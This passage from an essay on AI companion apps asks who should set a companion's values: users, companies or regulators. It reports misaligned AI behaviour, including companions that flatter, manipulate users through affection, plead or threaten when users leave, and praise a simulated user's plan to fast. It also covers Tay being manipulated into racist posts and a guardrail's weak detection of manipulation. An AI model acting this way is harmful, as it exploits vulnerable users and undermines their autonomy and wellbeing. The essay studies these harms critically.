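All of them want a companion that suits them better, but the case for giving them one differs a great deal.

### Why users should have a say

People disagree about what matters, and those who build chatbots aren't representative. *AI and My Values* cites a survey by Jakesch and colleagues in which AI practitioners rated the values of responsible AI as less important overall than other groups did. The practitioners put more weight on fairness, while the general public put safety, privacy and performance first. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues more broadly for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape" over AI that a few people control.

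The fact that people differ supports the Catholic's case most strongly, because people disagree, between religions and within them, about whether marriage is for life and who may marry whom. A company that gave every companion the same answer would take a side in millions of private conversations. Leaving the default alone wouldn't be neutral either. The model that read people's chats with Day underestimated how much they valued tradition, so a default may well serve religious users worst.

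The transgender woman hardly needs this argument, since almost nobody wants a companion that insults them. The argument also does little to support the man's request. People do differ in how much disagreement they enjoy, but his request doesn't give the companion any particular values, because it has to agree with him if he thinks on Monday that his brother is a liar and again if he thinks on Tuesday that he has wronged his brother. *AI and My Values* distinguishes values, which concern what is important, from beliefs, which concern what is true. The man wants control over both, but his beliefs aren't made true by his being different from other people.

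Users also know things a company can't. Only the transgender woman knows whether a joke about her voice feels affectionate or cruel. The Catholic knows whether she means the official teaching on divorce or the gentler version she hears from her parish priest, and an instruction to be "Catholic" doesn't specify which. The man knows a lot about his quarrels too, but he is asking the companion to ignore anything he has missed. It would be strange to defend that request by appealing to his knowledge, because one reason to respect what he knows is that it leads to better decisions.

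The relationship also belongs mostly to the user, who spends her evenings on it and lives with the results. People choose friends and spouses who share their faith without asking permission, so it is hard to see why the Catholic should need a company's approval for a companion that shares hers. The comparison works less well for the man, because a friend's support means something only if the friend could have refused it, and a companion set to take his side could not.

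### Fair rules for people who disagree

Somebody still has to decide what users may change. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that the aim in choosing such rules is to find "fair principles for alignment that receive reflective endorsement" from people whose moral beliefs vary widely, a phrase quoted in *AI and My Values*. He rejects the alternative of identifying the true morality and building it in, because people would still disagree about what it was, and whoever built it in would be imposing their view on everyone else.

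One way to find such principles is to look for rules that people with different outlooks accept for different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate. A second way is the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. People could also vote or deliberate.

Gabriel was writing about AI in general, but the veil of ignorance is also useful for thinking about companions. Behind it, you don't know whether you will be the transgender woman, the Catholic, or a gay man who also has a companion. You would want a rule against unwanted insults whoever you were. You would also have good reason to let users choose their own companion's view of marriage, but not anyone else's, because the Catholic would then get the view she wants without the gay man having to listen to it.

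Constant agreement is harder. You might turn out to be someone who wants uncomplicated support after work, or someone in the early stages of a manic episode who has decided to give away his savings. You would probably want a companion that could take your side about an annoying boss but not about the savings. (Someone else might accept the risk for the sake of being left alone. The veil removes people's bias towards their own position, but they can still weigh freedom and safety differently.)

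Research on *pluralistic alignment* asks how a model can serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. If a user asks whether divorce is wrong, an *Overton pluralistic* model sets out the range of reasonable answers. A *steerable* model answers from whichever outlook the user has chosen. A *distributional* model gives each answer about as often as people in a given population would.

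A companion that went through the full range of opinion whenever a Catholic user mentioned her wedding would be tiresome, and one that opposed divorce only on some days would seem erratic. For companions, pluralism therefore mostly means steerability, which lets users choose the companion's outlook. The company still has to decide which outlooks to offer.

*The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to divide that decision. Governments would set restrictions that no company or user could lift. Companies would add their own, and users would decide the rest. Personalisation can give people more autonomy and a more useful model, but it can also make them over-reliant, expose private information and polarise society.

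Under this scheme, the company would probably grant both the transgender woman's request and the Catholic's. The main argument against the Catholic's request is polarisation, since people whose companions all share their outlook may meet fewer opposing views. That could be harmful, but people already choose churches, newspapers and friends that share their outlook. Whether the company grants the man's request would depend on how seriously it takes over-reliance.

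### Harm to other people

Limits are easiest to defend when they protect someone outside the conversation. Suppose the Catholic asks her companion to help her write anonymous letters to scare off her daughter's girlfriend. The companion's view of marriage hasn't changed, but the request now affects someone else. A company can have the companion refuse to help with the letters without changing its view of marriage.

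Microsoft's Tay is the classic case of users influencing a chatbot in ways that harm others. Hostile users got it to post racist messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline within a day of its release in March 2016. Because Tay posted in public, a few users affected everyone who read its posts. If someone teaches a private companion to talk like that, only that person has to read it.

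Characters that users publish fall in between. A woman who writes a contemptuous husband for herself sets the values of one relationship, but if she publishes him, strangers may meet him without knowing what he is like. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees met a companion this way, and it threatened suicide. It makes sense to give users more freedom over characters they keep to themselves and to require an honest description of those they publish.

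Private companions could still harm other people indirectly. A man who spends every evening with a companion that shares his contempt for women may treat his colleagues worse. But his friends or the novels he reads could have the same effect, and a company would have to police private fiction on a guess about how he behaves elsewhere to prevent it. Good evidence that such companions change how people treat others would strengthen the case for a limit.

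### Harm to the user

Restricting adults' choices for their own protection needs a stronger reason, because adults may generally take risks. The danger of constant agreement is sometimes reason enough. When a simulated user told Replika that she planned to eat nothing the next day, it praised her. A companion instructed to always agree would have to do the same.

Refusing the man's whole request because of such cases would be excessive. The companion could agree with him about football, his boss and his taste in furniture, but not about anything likely to end in serious injury or the loss of his home. The company should tell him about this exception in advance, because otherwise he may think his one remaining friend has turned on him.

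The Catholic's request could also become dangerous if her husband beat her and the companion kept insisting that marriage is for life. But Catholic canon law allows a spouse in serious danger to separate, so a companion can share her faith and still urge her to leave. The transgender woman's request raises no such problem, because there is no obvious way the insults would make her safer.

### Children

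Children complicate all of this because they are still working out what they value. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. The posters described companions as a source of comfort and a place to explore their identity or rehearse relationships. They also described dependence, trouble at school, and companions that drifted into romantic or sexual roles they didn't want. Knowing that the companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt, obligation or grief. (The researchers had searched for words associated with attachment and distress, so the posts can't show how common any of this is.)

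A 14-year-old has at least as strong a claim as an adult to a companion that stops insulting her when she asks. She has a weaker claim to one that always agrees with her, partly because adolescents are still learning to handle conflict. Namvarpour and colleagues note that companions may make it easier to avoid the disagreement and negotiation that human relationships involve.

In the marriage request, it may be unclear who should count as the user. Parents usually have a say in their children's religious upbringing, which supports letting them set the religious views of a child's companion. But if the child is a gay teenager, this may take away the only place where he feels able to talk, and the argument that the relationship belongs to the user favours letting him decide. A reasonable minimum is that the companion doesn't insult him, whatever the parent has chosen.

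Any special rule for children also depends on knowing who is a child. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those that the Reddit study's selection model labelled as teenagers' were labelled correctly, but the model missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts. A company with months of someone's chats has more evidence, but it will still make both kinds of mistake. An adult it mistakes for a child could lose access to her AI partner.

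### What a user wants now and what she would want later

A user can want something in the moment that she wouldn't want if she thought it over calmly and knew all the relevant facts. A wish she would still have after such thinking has her *reflective endorsement*. What users want and what they would reflectively endorse can differ on a large scale, as OpenAI found when testers liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

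What a user wants now and what is good for her in the long term are especially likely to differ in a close relationship, because the relationship changes what she wants. In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI should be judged partly by how it behaves within the relationship it helps to create. They ask whether it serves the user's long-term interests as well as her present ones, whether she keeps her autonomy, and whether it supports or replaces her ties to other people. They warn of *social reward hacking*, in which an AI uses social cues such as affection to get the responses its training rewards, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing.

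The transgender woman is unlikely to decide on reflection that she wants the insults back. The Catholic has probably held her view of marriage for years and had plenty of chances to reconsider. But she may yet lose her faith or fall in love with a divorced man, and then a companion that kept following the old instruction would be holding her to something she no longer believes. (She might want exactly that. People sometimes ask for help in advance with keeping a commitment through a period of doubt, as someone who has given up drinking might.)

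The man's wish is the least likely to last. On a bad evening he wants someone to agree that his brother is a liar, but a month later he may wish that someone had told him to ring his brother.

It doesn't follow that his companion should act on a guess about what he will want in a month. OpenAI addresses this problem in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency. OpenAI wants the model to raise things users may have overlooked and help them reflect, without treating its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made.

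OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. This case is fairly easy because a warning barely inconveniences the user. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the document's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The man's request is difficult because a companion that keeps mentioning what he might have overlooked would break his instruction to always agree with him. The app could instead ask him, when he writes the instruction, whether it should still apply if he is about to end a friendship, then ask again every few months. This would let him reflect at a calmer time and leave the decision to him.

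### When the companion shapes the wish

Asking again helps less if the companion has since changed what the user thinks. Several of Chen and Hiniker's 16 interviewees described something like this. One woman decided to delete her companion after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but their farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". A man who wanted to leave the app Kindroid went back because its animated characters seemed so alive. Another woman had to swear repeatedly to her companion that she loved him, and came to think he might need company more than she did.

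A companion can also influence how much a user trusts it. One interviewee told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that every retreat protected her from getting hurt and was "a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and sought its judgement more often.

A user whose AI companion has been agreeing with her might ask it to always agree. She would mean it, but the companion's earlier agreement would have helped produce the wish. Her consent could show that the arrangement suits her, or that it has influenced what she wants.

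A wish is easier to interpret when the companion's behaviour is unlikely to have caused it. The transgender woman's companion probably did not cause her wish, because she wants it to stop what it has been doing. The Catholic's companion probably did not cause hers either, because she held her beliefs before she installed the app. Neither reason applies to the man's wish if his companion has been agreeing with him for months.

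Influence alone isn't manipulation. Friends and spouses often change what we want, and we usually still think of those wants as our own. Chen and Hiniker worry about influence that serves someone else. They define *relationship-based deceptive patterns* as interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own.

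Their interviews don't establish that companies planned the pleading, because a model trained on romance fiction may plead without anyone asking it to. But a company that earns more when users stay has little financial reason to remove a tearful farewell that brings them back.

Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully and match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to raise it. This would also make it easier to tell whether a user consents to the relationship, because if Amy can leave without her companion protesting, her decision to stay is better evidence of what she wants.

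### A rational user can drift too

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that even a level-headed user would notice what was happening. Yao uses *alignment drift* for a gradual process in which a model's replies depend less on the user's current message and more on the history of the interaction, while still seeming helpful. The model's inference about what the user needs shapes each reply, which then stays in the context and influences the next inference.

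In Yao's main example, a tired worker repeatedly tells a chatbot that she doesn't want to finish a report that night. The chatbot treats each refusal as a sign that she needs an easier way to write it. She eventually gives in, finishes the report and trusts the chatbot more.

Yao also cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues that leaves out emotions, social needs and unclear goals. The user in the model updates her beliefs rationally as she receives new information, but can still come to believe something false.

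An invented example shows one way this could happen. Amy thinks there is a 50% chance that her friends look down on her, and she keeps asking Alex about it. She assumes that he would agree 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Each time he agrees, she therefore doubles the odds:

> odds after five agreements = 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1
>
> probability = 32 / 33 ≈ 97%

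Her arithmetic is fine, but she is wrong about Alex. If he agrees equally often whether or not a suggestion is true, his answers give her no evidence and her estimate should still be 50%. She has also counted five answers as independent evidence, although they all come from the same model and nearly the same history.

Yao's paper is conceptual and has no data from users. It also assumes that the model picks whichever reply is most likely to keep the user talking, which may be true of some companions and not others. But Yao makes the good point that people who dislike the way a chatbot treats them tend to leave, while those who stay keep giving it feedback that makes it suit them better. So even if nearly all long-term users are satisfied, that is weak evidence that a companion would be good for a new user.

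A companion that understands its user well could do more harm than one that only flatters her. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang warn of *weaponized empathy*, in which a chatbot that knows a person's values but isn't aligned with her welfare uses its apparent understanding to deceive or misdirect her. If Amy prizes loyalty, for example, Alex could call an evening with her friends disloyal, an accusation that would probably fail with someone who prizes adventure.

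This warning describes a risk that the study didn't observe, but it shows an awkward side effect of letting people set values. The Catholic has to tell her companion what marriage means to her before it can share her view, and a badly designed companion could use that information to make cancelling her subscription feel like a divorce.

### Where OpenAI draws the line

Under OpenAI's current rules, the company sets the boundaries, app developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the company's guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation.

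According to Mowshowitz, the update left the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI (2025) set it out in an earlier version, from October 2025:

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in messages it adds | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | The company that builds an app on the model, or defaults in the Model Spec | The levels above, and developers in the case of defaults |
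| User | The person chatting, or defaults in the Model Spec | The levels above, and users in the case of defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Developers and users, even by implication |

Users can override some guidelines without saying so explicitly. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't have to add that the pirate may swear.

Under these rules, the transgender woman's request should be straightforward in ChatGPT, because a model should honour users' instructions unless they conflict with higher-level instructions. The Catholic's request should usually succeed too, at least for a character who shares her faith. The October update also dropped most of the detailed style rules so that the model's style can follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

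The man can ask for a warm character who takes his side, but he can't override a root rule by telling the companion to agree with him. The passage on immediate approval also shows that OpenAI doesn't want its models to treat pleasing him as their only goal.

On a companion app that runs on an OpenAI model, the developer's instructions take priority over the user's. If the developer calls for a husband who belittles his wife, that instruction could override Amy's request for respect. OpenAI explained in the October 2025 version that it gives developers broad latitude because those who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". This reasoning is much less convincing for companions than for customer-service chatbots, because an annoyed customer can go elsewhere, while a companion's user may put up with rules they hate to avoid losing someone they love.

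Amy does outrank Alex, because in the October 2025 version a model's own earlier messages carry no authority. If Alex once wrote that Amy must never wear the skirt again, the model shouldn't treat that as an instruction, although the line can still influence its replies as context. The October update also added guidance on memory. The model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or letting old information override the details of a new request.

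All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. KIberblick points out that OpenAI says the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A user can cite the document in a complaint but can't rely on it to predict a model's next reply.

### Companion platforms and the law

Companion platforms set their own limits. Character.AI prohibits content including hate speech and pornography. In October 2025 it announced a ban on open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18, which took effect that November. Adults can still create a devoutly Catholic husband or a shameless flatterer, but the ban applies to every minor, even a 17-year-old who has thought carefully about the choice.

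California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

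The law deals mainly with deception, self-harm and children, and leaves a companion's views on marriage to the company and the user. An adult can ask for constant agreement, but the operator must still follow its suicide procedure, whatever the user has asked for.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft called for training data in line with "core socialist values", which would let the state set some of a companion's values before any company or user had a say. It would also require a guardian's consent before a child could use a service for emotional companionship, and a reminder to users after two hours of continuous use. Companies would be barred from manipulating users emotionally and from designing services to make users dependent or replace human contact.

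The draft also required companies offering emotional companionship to provide an easy way to leave and barred them from obstructing users who wanted to. California's SB 243 has no such rule, so it doesn't stop a companion from pleading with an adult who is trying to say goodbye.

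## Dividing the work between users and companies

By now Amy has argued with Alex, rewritten his description, collected 80 test replies and written to the company. Xiao and colleagues think much of this kind of work shouldn't fall to users. That position is slightly awkward for them because they built Minion, a tool that helps users do this work, but they say openly that they don't recommend Minion as a product.

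### What a quarrel with a companion lacks

Users quarrel with AI companions much as people quarrel with each other, by explaining, pleading, setting limits and losing their tempers. Xiao and colleagues argue that these methods work between people because both sides have something to lose, both remember what they agreed, and whoever did wrong can make amends. They say all three conditions are missing with a companion, so the apparent negotiation is safety work that the user does alone.

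The claim about *shared risk* is the easiest to accept. A man who insults his girlfriend may lose her, but nothing bad happens to Alex, the companion, if Amy leaves. The company may lose a customer, but it isn't part of the conversation and probably doesn't know about the quarrel. The claim is weaker if, as some users believe, a companion can be wronged.

The lack of shared risk also has advantages for users. One Minion participant found conflicts with AI easier because there is "no emotional baggage", and another felt free to say what they really thought.

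*Shared memory* is less straightforward. Xiao and colleagues say that companions forgot or overrode limits that users had set, but their study is weak evidence of forgetting. Each task was a single conversation with an unfamiliar character, and participants mainly described having to repeat a limit before the character first accepted it, which suggests stubbornness rather than forgetting. Fan and colleagues provide better evidence of relapse, since some of their interviewees' companions apologised and then went back to their old remarks.

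Better memory would help with relapse, but only up to a point. To keep an agreement, the app has to put it into the context and the model then has to follow it. Suppose that Alex keeps his agreement about the skirt 90% of the time when it is in the context and 40% of the time when it isn't. These numbers are invented:

> agreement retrieved 60% of the time: 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 70% kept
>
> agreement retrieved 95% of the time: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 87.5% kept
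>
> agreement always retrieved: 90% kept

Better retrieval cuts the failure rate from 30% to 12.5%, a difference Amy would certainly notice. But even with perfect memory the rate is still 10%, because a companion can remember a promise and still break it. The companion that apologised for its sexual remarks at dinner and then made more presumably still had the user's request in its context.

If two people disagree about what they agreed, neither can rewrite the other's memory. In a companion app, however, the model may summarise the agreement in its own words, and the company can change or delete the summary. A record that Amy can read, and that the app can't alter without telling her, would come closer to a shared memory. This part of the argument therefore depends on how companies build their apps, and it could become much weaker within a few years.

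Real repair is harder to engineer. In the Minion study, companions apologized when asked, but nobody became accountable for the insult. A more capable model could write a more moving apology without changing that. The company, unlike the companion, can admit a fault, correct the model, refund a subscription or pay damages.

### Findings and moral arguments

Even if all three conditions are missing, the company doesn't necessarily have to do the work. A novel shares none of its reader's risks, doesn't remember her objections and can't make amends, yet few people would want the publisher to step in whenever a character upsets her. Assigning the work to the company requires a further premise, such as that a company should be responsible for a product if it offers the product as a relationship and only the company can fully change it. This premise is plausible, but no study of users could establish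 it.

Xiao and colleagues are careful about this difference. Their main claims have quite different standing:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Participants found it tiring to restate their limits | Finding from interviews and diaries |
| Some characters never gave way | Finding from the Minion tasks |
| Negotiation with a companion is one-sided | Interpretation, based on theories of human conflict |
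| Tools like Minion may make this work seem normal | Interpretation that nobody has tested |
| Companies should prevent certain harms themselves | Moral argument |

They also didn't study how companies make decisions. When they write that safety work is pushed onto users, they are describing how it looks to users and make no claim about what companies intend.

### Which conflicts to leave to users

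Xiao and colleagues would leave a conflict to the user only if three conditions hold. It must be an ordinary disagreement, such as one about horror films. Any help must be optional and come only when the user asks for it. Working through the disagreement must also be worth something to the user, as it may be for someone who likes a companion with opinions.

They want companies and policymakers to prevent, detect and remedy the harm in two kinds of case, rather than rely mainly on users to negotiate. In the first, the companion attacks the user's identity or dignity, for example by telling a lesbian to try being bisexual. In the second, the user can't win the conflict because the persona or the company's rules leave no room for a concession. In both, tools for users would only help them name the harm, set limits, leave and reach a human being.

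Amy's quarrel over a short skirt shows how hard it can be to draw the line. The subject sounds like a matter of taste, but Xiao and colleagues describe Amy as feeling disrespected and judged. What Alex does is probably a better guide than what the quarrel is about. Disliking the skirt is an ordinary disagreement, but if he orders her to change, he is denying that the decision is hers.

Conflicts that users can't win should also be divided by who controls their source. If Amy wrote the persona, she can't resolve the conflict within the conversation, but she can edit the persona. If a stranger or the company controls the source, someone else has to act.

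Neither category covers harm that causes no conflict, such as Replika's praise for a simulated user's plan to fast. Companies have at least as strong a reason to act on these cases as on insults, because users don't correct behavior they don't object to.

### Emotional cost, unequal skill and profit

Fan and colleagues want to support user-driven value alignment, but they have several worries about it. The best supported is the emotional cost, since some of their interviewees argued for hours and ended up worse off. They compare users with content moderators, who often suffer psychological harm from what they review. (Moderators are at least paid for it.)

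They also worry that the people with the most technical knowledge and emotional strength will get the best companions. Their interviews can't show whether this happens because all 20 participants were experienced users. In the Minion study, novices and people who had trouble at the start relied most on the drafted replies, which hints at this problem.

A third worry is that companies will treat users' efforts as a substitute for their own. Fan and colleagues therefore want participation to be voluntary and to put users' wellbeing first. Neither research team shows a company cutting its safety work because users were doing it, so the worry is reasonable but unproven.

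Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, offer a reason for the suspicion. They adapt "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for attachments that promise happiness but get in its way. A lonely person turns to a companion app for closeness, while the company needs her to keep using it. Muldoon and Parke call this the *engagement–wellbeing paradox*, because the company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it offers to relieve. Only the user can get hurt, yet the company can change the companion's personality or add new charges without asking her.

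Their evidence includes Replika advertisements aimed at lonely men and people with childhood trauma, and reports of companions that sent unrequested voice messages which users had to pay to hear. They also cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. Advertising would make the problem worse because income would depend on how long people use the app. A subscriber who chats for an extra hour brings in no more money and uses more computing, though the company still wants her to renew.

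Muldoon and Parke's argument is theoretical, and they accept that these dynamics don't affect every user. They also leave out general-purpose chatbots, whose makers have different incentives, so the argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to the many people whose companions run on ChatGPT.

Companies' commercial interests sometimes match those of users. Insults drive customers away, so a company has good reason to stop them. It has much less reason to remove jealousy that users find flattering. Market pressure should therefore help most with the behaviour people complain about and least with the behaviour that keeps them attached.

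Even Fan and colleagues' advice to designers leans towards keeping customers. They want apps to show users how to correct a companion "rather than leaving the platform out of frustration", although they say elsewhere that leaving can be the better choice.

### What users like about being in control

Users who complain about their companions don't necessarily want companies to take over. Many who complained to other users about their companions also complained about what companies did. In the posts that Xiao and colleagues collected, people objected to aggressive filters, deleted messages and forced resets. Some said the deletions stopped them from answering the companion, or that losing a conversation erased a shared history.

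Filters also cut short two Minion tasks, one with a rich woman who despised the poor and one with a husband who criticised his wife's weight. Blocking the replies removed the insults, but it also ended the arguments before the participants could get an acknowledgement.

Six participants liked deciding for themselves when they needed help. One disliked it when a system "pops up a notification box without my permission". Control mattered in the relationship too, and one woman found it uncomfortable and even frightening to lose control when her companion wouldn't give in. But one participant wanted a companion to respect their choices "based on equality rather than blind agreement".

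These preferences are compatible with the case for company responsibility, because users can want the option of correcting a companion without wanting to be responsible for fixing its faults. The complaints about filters also come from people annoyed enough to post, and someone whose app blocked a slur without their noticing would have nothing to complain about.

### People who would rather not intervene

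Some people don't want this work even when a tool makes it easier. For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) held four workshops of about three hours each with 12 participants who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks beforehand, participants kept a diary of replies that didn't fit what they needed or cared about. In the workshops, they identified the values at stake, chose images to express how they would like to deal with the problem, and sketched controls for doing so.

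In their diaries, participants reported invented sources, a bias towards American history and advice that one of them considered unethical. Those with more technical experience were more willing to experiment with fixes. One participant knew no tricks for writing better prompts and "wasn't really interested to learn". Another spent longer prompting the model for a drawing than drawing it by hand would have taken.

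Several participants said they wouldn't always want to correct the model or reflect on what had gone wrong. One group, which was concerned with research on vulnerable people, treated withdrawing from the model as a legitimate choice and not as a failure. Participants also proposed daily usage limits and a guide that would tell them when the model was unlikely to be useful. (One suggested a "shut-the-fuck-up button", which would at least be easy to understand.)

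Drawing on what participants said, Arzberger and colleagues conclude that systems should ask for users' help only when the stakes are high or a value is clearly involved. They also take the moral position that users' participation doesn't relieve developers of responsibility.

The study is small, its participants came through the researchers' academic networks, and nobody built the proposed controls. It also concerns AI research assistants, which are much easier to stop using than a companion someone loves. Still, it is notable that some participants preferred not to take part in alignment, even though the workshops asked them to imagine doing so.

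### What companies can catch first

A company can spare its users some of this work by choosing a safer model, even if it is too small to train its own. In stress tests by Liao and colleagues, two models with openly available weights, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, behaved unsafely in 7% and 43% of conversations, respectively.

The tests need to use long conversations and cover relationships. Of the seven-reply conversations that went wrong, 44% did so only after the third reply. A general safety test could also easily miss that the five safest models failed more often on control, manipulation, infidelity and disregard for the user (9.5% on average) than on the other nine kinds of harm (6.4%).

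Tests can also find harm that users wouldn't report. Juneja and Lomidze used an automated browser to talk with Replika, so outsiders can run such tests without the company's help. The rate of harmful replies was highest, at 62.5%, when simulated users with eating disorders talked about making up for having eaten. A company that knew this could work on those situations first, without making the companion colder in other conversations.

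The other opportunity comes after the model has written a reply but before the user sees it. Liao and colleagues trained a guardrail called CompanionGuard, a second model that reads the conversation and judges whether the latest reply is unsafe. They tested it on 857 examples. Its published scores imply these results:

| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 528 unsafe examples | 390 (74%) | 138 (26%) |
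| 329 safe examples | 89 (27%) | 240 (73%) |

CompanionGuard detects some kinds of harm better than others. Liao and colleagues use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a guardrail misses harm or raises false alarms. CompanionGuard scored 78 for control and 76 for infidelity, but only 46 for manipulation and 24 for disregard. It would therefore be much better at catching Alex when he orders Amy to change than when he brushes off something that matters to her. It is still an improvement on the general-purpose guardrail it was built from, which scored zero on all four.

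CompanionGuard's test results may overstate how well it works, because a language model labelled the test examples, and they came from the same kind of invented conversation as the training data. On a collection of real companion conversations, its overall score for detecting unsafe replies fell from 77 to 59.

False alarms are the bigger obstacle to using the guardrail as an automatic filter. Many of the safe examples are unusually hard to judge because they stop just before a conversation went wrong, so ordinary chats should produce fewer false alarms. But suppose 1% of ordinary replies are unsafe, and the guardrail catches 74% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 replies, it would flag about 7 unsafe ones and 50 harmless ones, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

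Deleting every flagged reply would give users the kind of filter they complain about. An app could instead have the model rewrite a flagged reply before the user sees it. A false alarm would then do little harm, though it may weaken a fictional villain's dialogue. The app could reserve visible interruptions for the most dangerous cases, such as encouragement to self-harm.

### Design choices and the evidence for them

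Xiao and colleagues and Fan and colleagues recommend several features that would leave users in control while asking less of them. The evidence shows that people need such features more clearly than it shows that the features would work:

| Feature | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A recognised way to step out of role-play | Users already improvise one with bracketed messages, with mixed results |
| Help that waits to be asked for | Minion participants liked it, but nobody compared it with automatic help |
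| Easy exit | Users describe companions that plead or threaten when they try to leave |
| Channels between users and experts | A proposal, based on users who felt that developers ignored them |
| Shared community advice | Users already exchange it, but nobody has checked which advice works |

A *recognised way to step out of role-play* could be a pause button. A character may ignore a bracketed message, but a button can make the app itself act. When Amy presses it, the app could suspend Alex's persona, ask what she wants to change, and save her answer as a rule for every later conversation. She could then resume the scene, return to an earlier point or stop. Xiao and colleagues want such a switch to work in both directions and to affect what the companion does afterwards. Without that lasting effect, Alex would apologise to Amy again but behave as before.

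Offering help only when users ask for it avoids interrupting the many who are enjoying a fictional fight. But someone who is frightened, or who doesn't realise that anything is wrong, may never ask, so this approach suits disagreements about taste much better than emergencies. The help should also include replies that refuse or end the conversation. Xiao and colleagues admit that their own tool leaned towards reconciliation, and they want options for leaving to be just as visible as conciliatory ones.

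*Easy exit* means users can end a conversation or relationship without justifying themselves, keep their history, and find human support if they are distressed. Companies profit when users stay, so regulators may have to require easy exit. Researchers could test it by giving some users a companion that says goodbye once and others the usual companion, then asking both groups a month later whether they were glad to have left or stayed.

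Fan and colleagues propose two-way *channels between users and experts*. Users would send structured reports, and developers would reply with specific advice or say where they need more information. Amy could stop editing her description of Alex, for example, if developers told her that it was fine and the fault was in the model. A form that only collects complaints would add to her work.

*Shared community advice* could spare beginners trial and error. Fan and colleagues suggest a dedicated forum where users vote for the methods that work best, and one of Arzberger and colleagues' participants proposed a shared library of prompts. But people vote soon after the companion apologizes, when nearly every method seems to work. The forum would be more useful if users listed the app, model and date with each tip, and said whether the change lasted in a new conversation. Volunteers would also be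 doing the company's support work without pay, which is the problem Fan and colleagues worry about.

### When leaving is better than repairing

Fan and colleagues borrow a distinction between *repair* and *refusal* from research on technology design. They argue that refusal can be better when a system takes far more effort than it is worth, or when a person relies on it at the expense of other people. Xiao and colleagues likewise want designers to treat ending a relationship as a proper outcome rather than a failed repair.

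A user has the strongest reason to leave when the companion frightens her, encourages her to hurt herself or threatens to hurt itself if she goes. She doesn't have to send it another carefully worded message, and she should talk to a person if the threat has shaken her.

Leaving also makes sense when Amy can't fix the remaining fault. Alex still objects to the skirt in about a quarter of new chats, even after she has changed everything she can. She might decide that this is tolerable in an otherwise happy relationship. But if she has started to avoid mentioning her friends or what she is wearing, she is adapting to Alex, and trying more repairs mostly gives her more practice at adapting.

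The effect on the rest of her life matters too. Muldoon and Parke argue that an undemanding companion can replace human relationships and leave people less able to cope with the friction in them. This would be a reason to leave even a companion that never says anything offensive. But it won't apply to everyone. Fan and colleagues quote a Reddit user who hadn't come out as transgender and who called AI companions "one of the few sources of comfort" they had. Telling that person to delete the app would be careless unless they had somewhere else to turn.

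None of these studies compared people who left with people who stayed, following both over time, so they offer little evidence of how users feel a year later. Users who leave don't have to give up companions altogether. Amy could drop the character but keep the app, or move to a company whose model behaves better.

It would help her to set a limit while she is calm, such as two more evenings on the problem. Otherwise each new apology gives her a reason to try again. If she does leave, she can first save the conversations she loved, and she doesn't have to ask Alex what he thinks.
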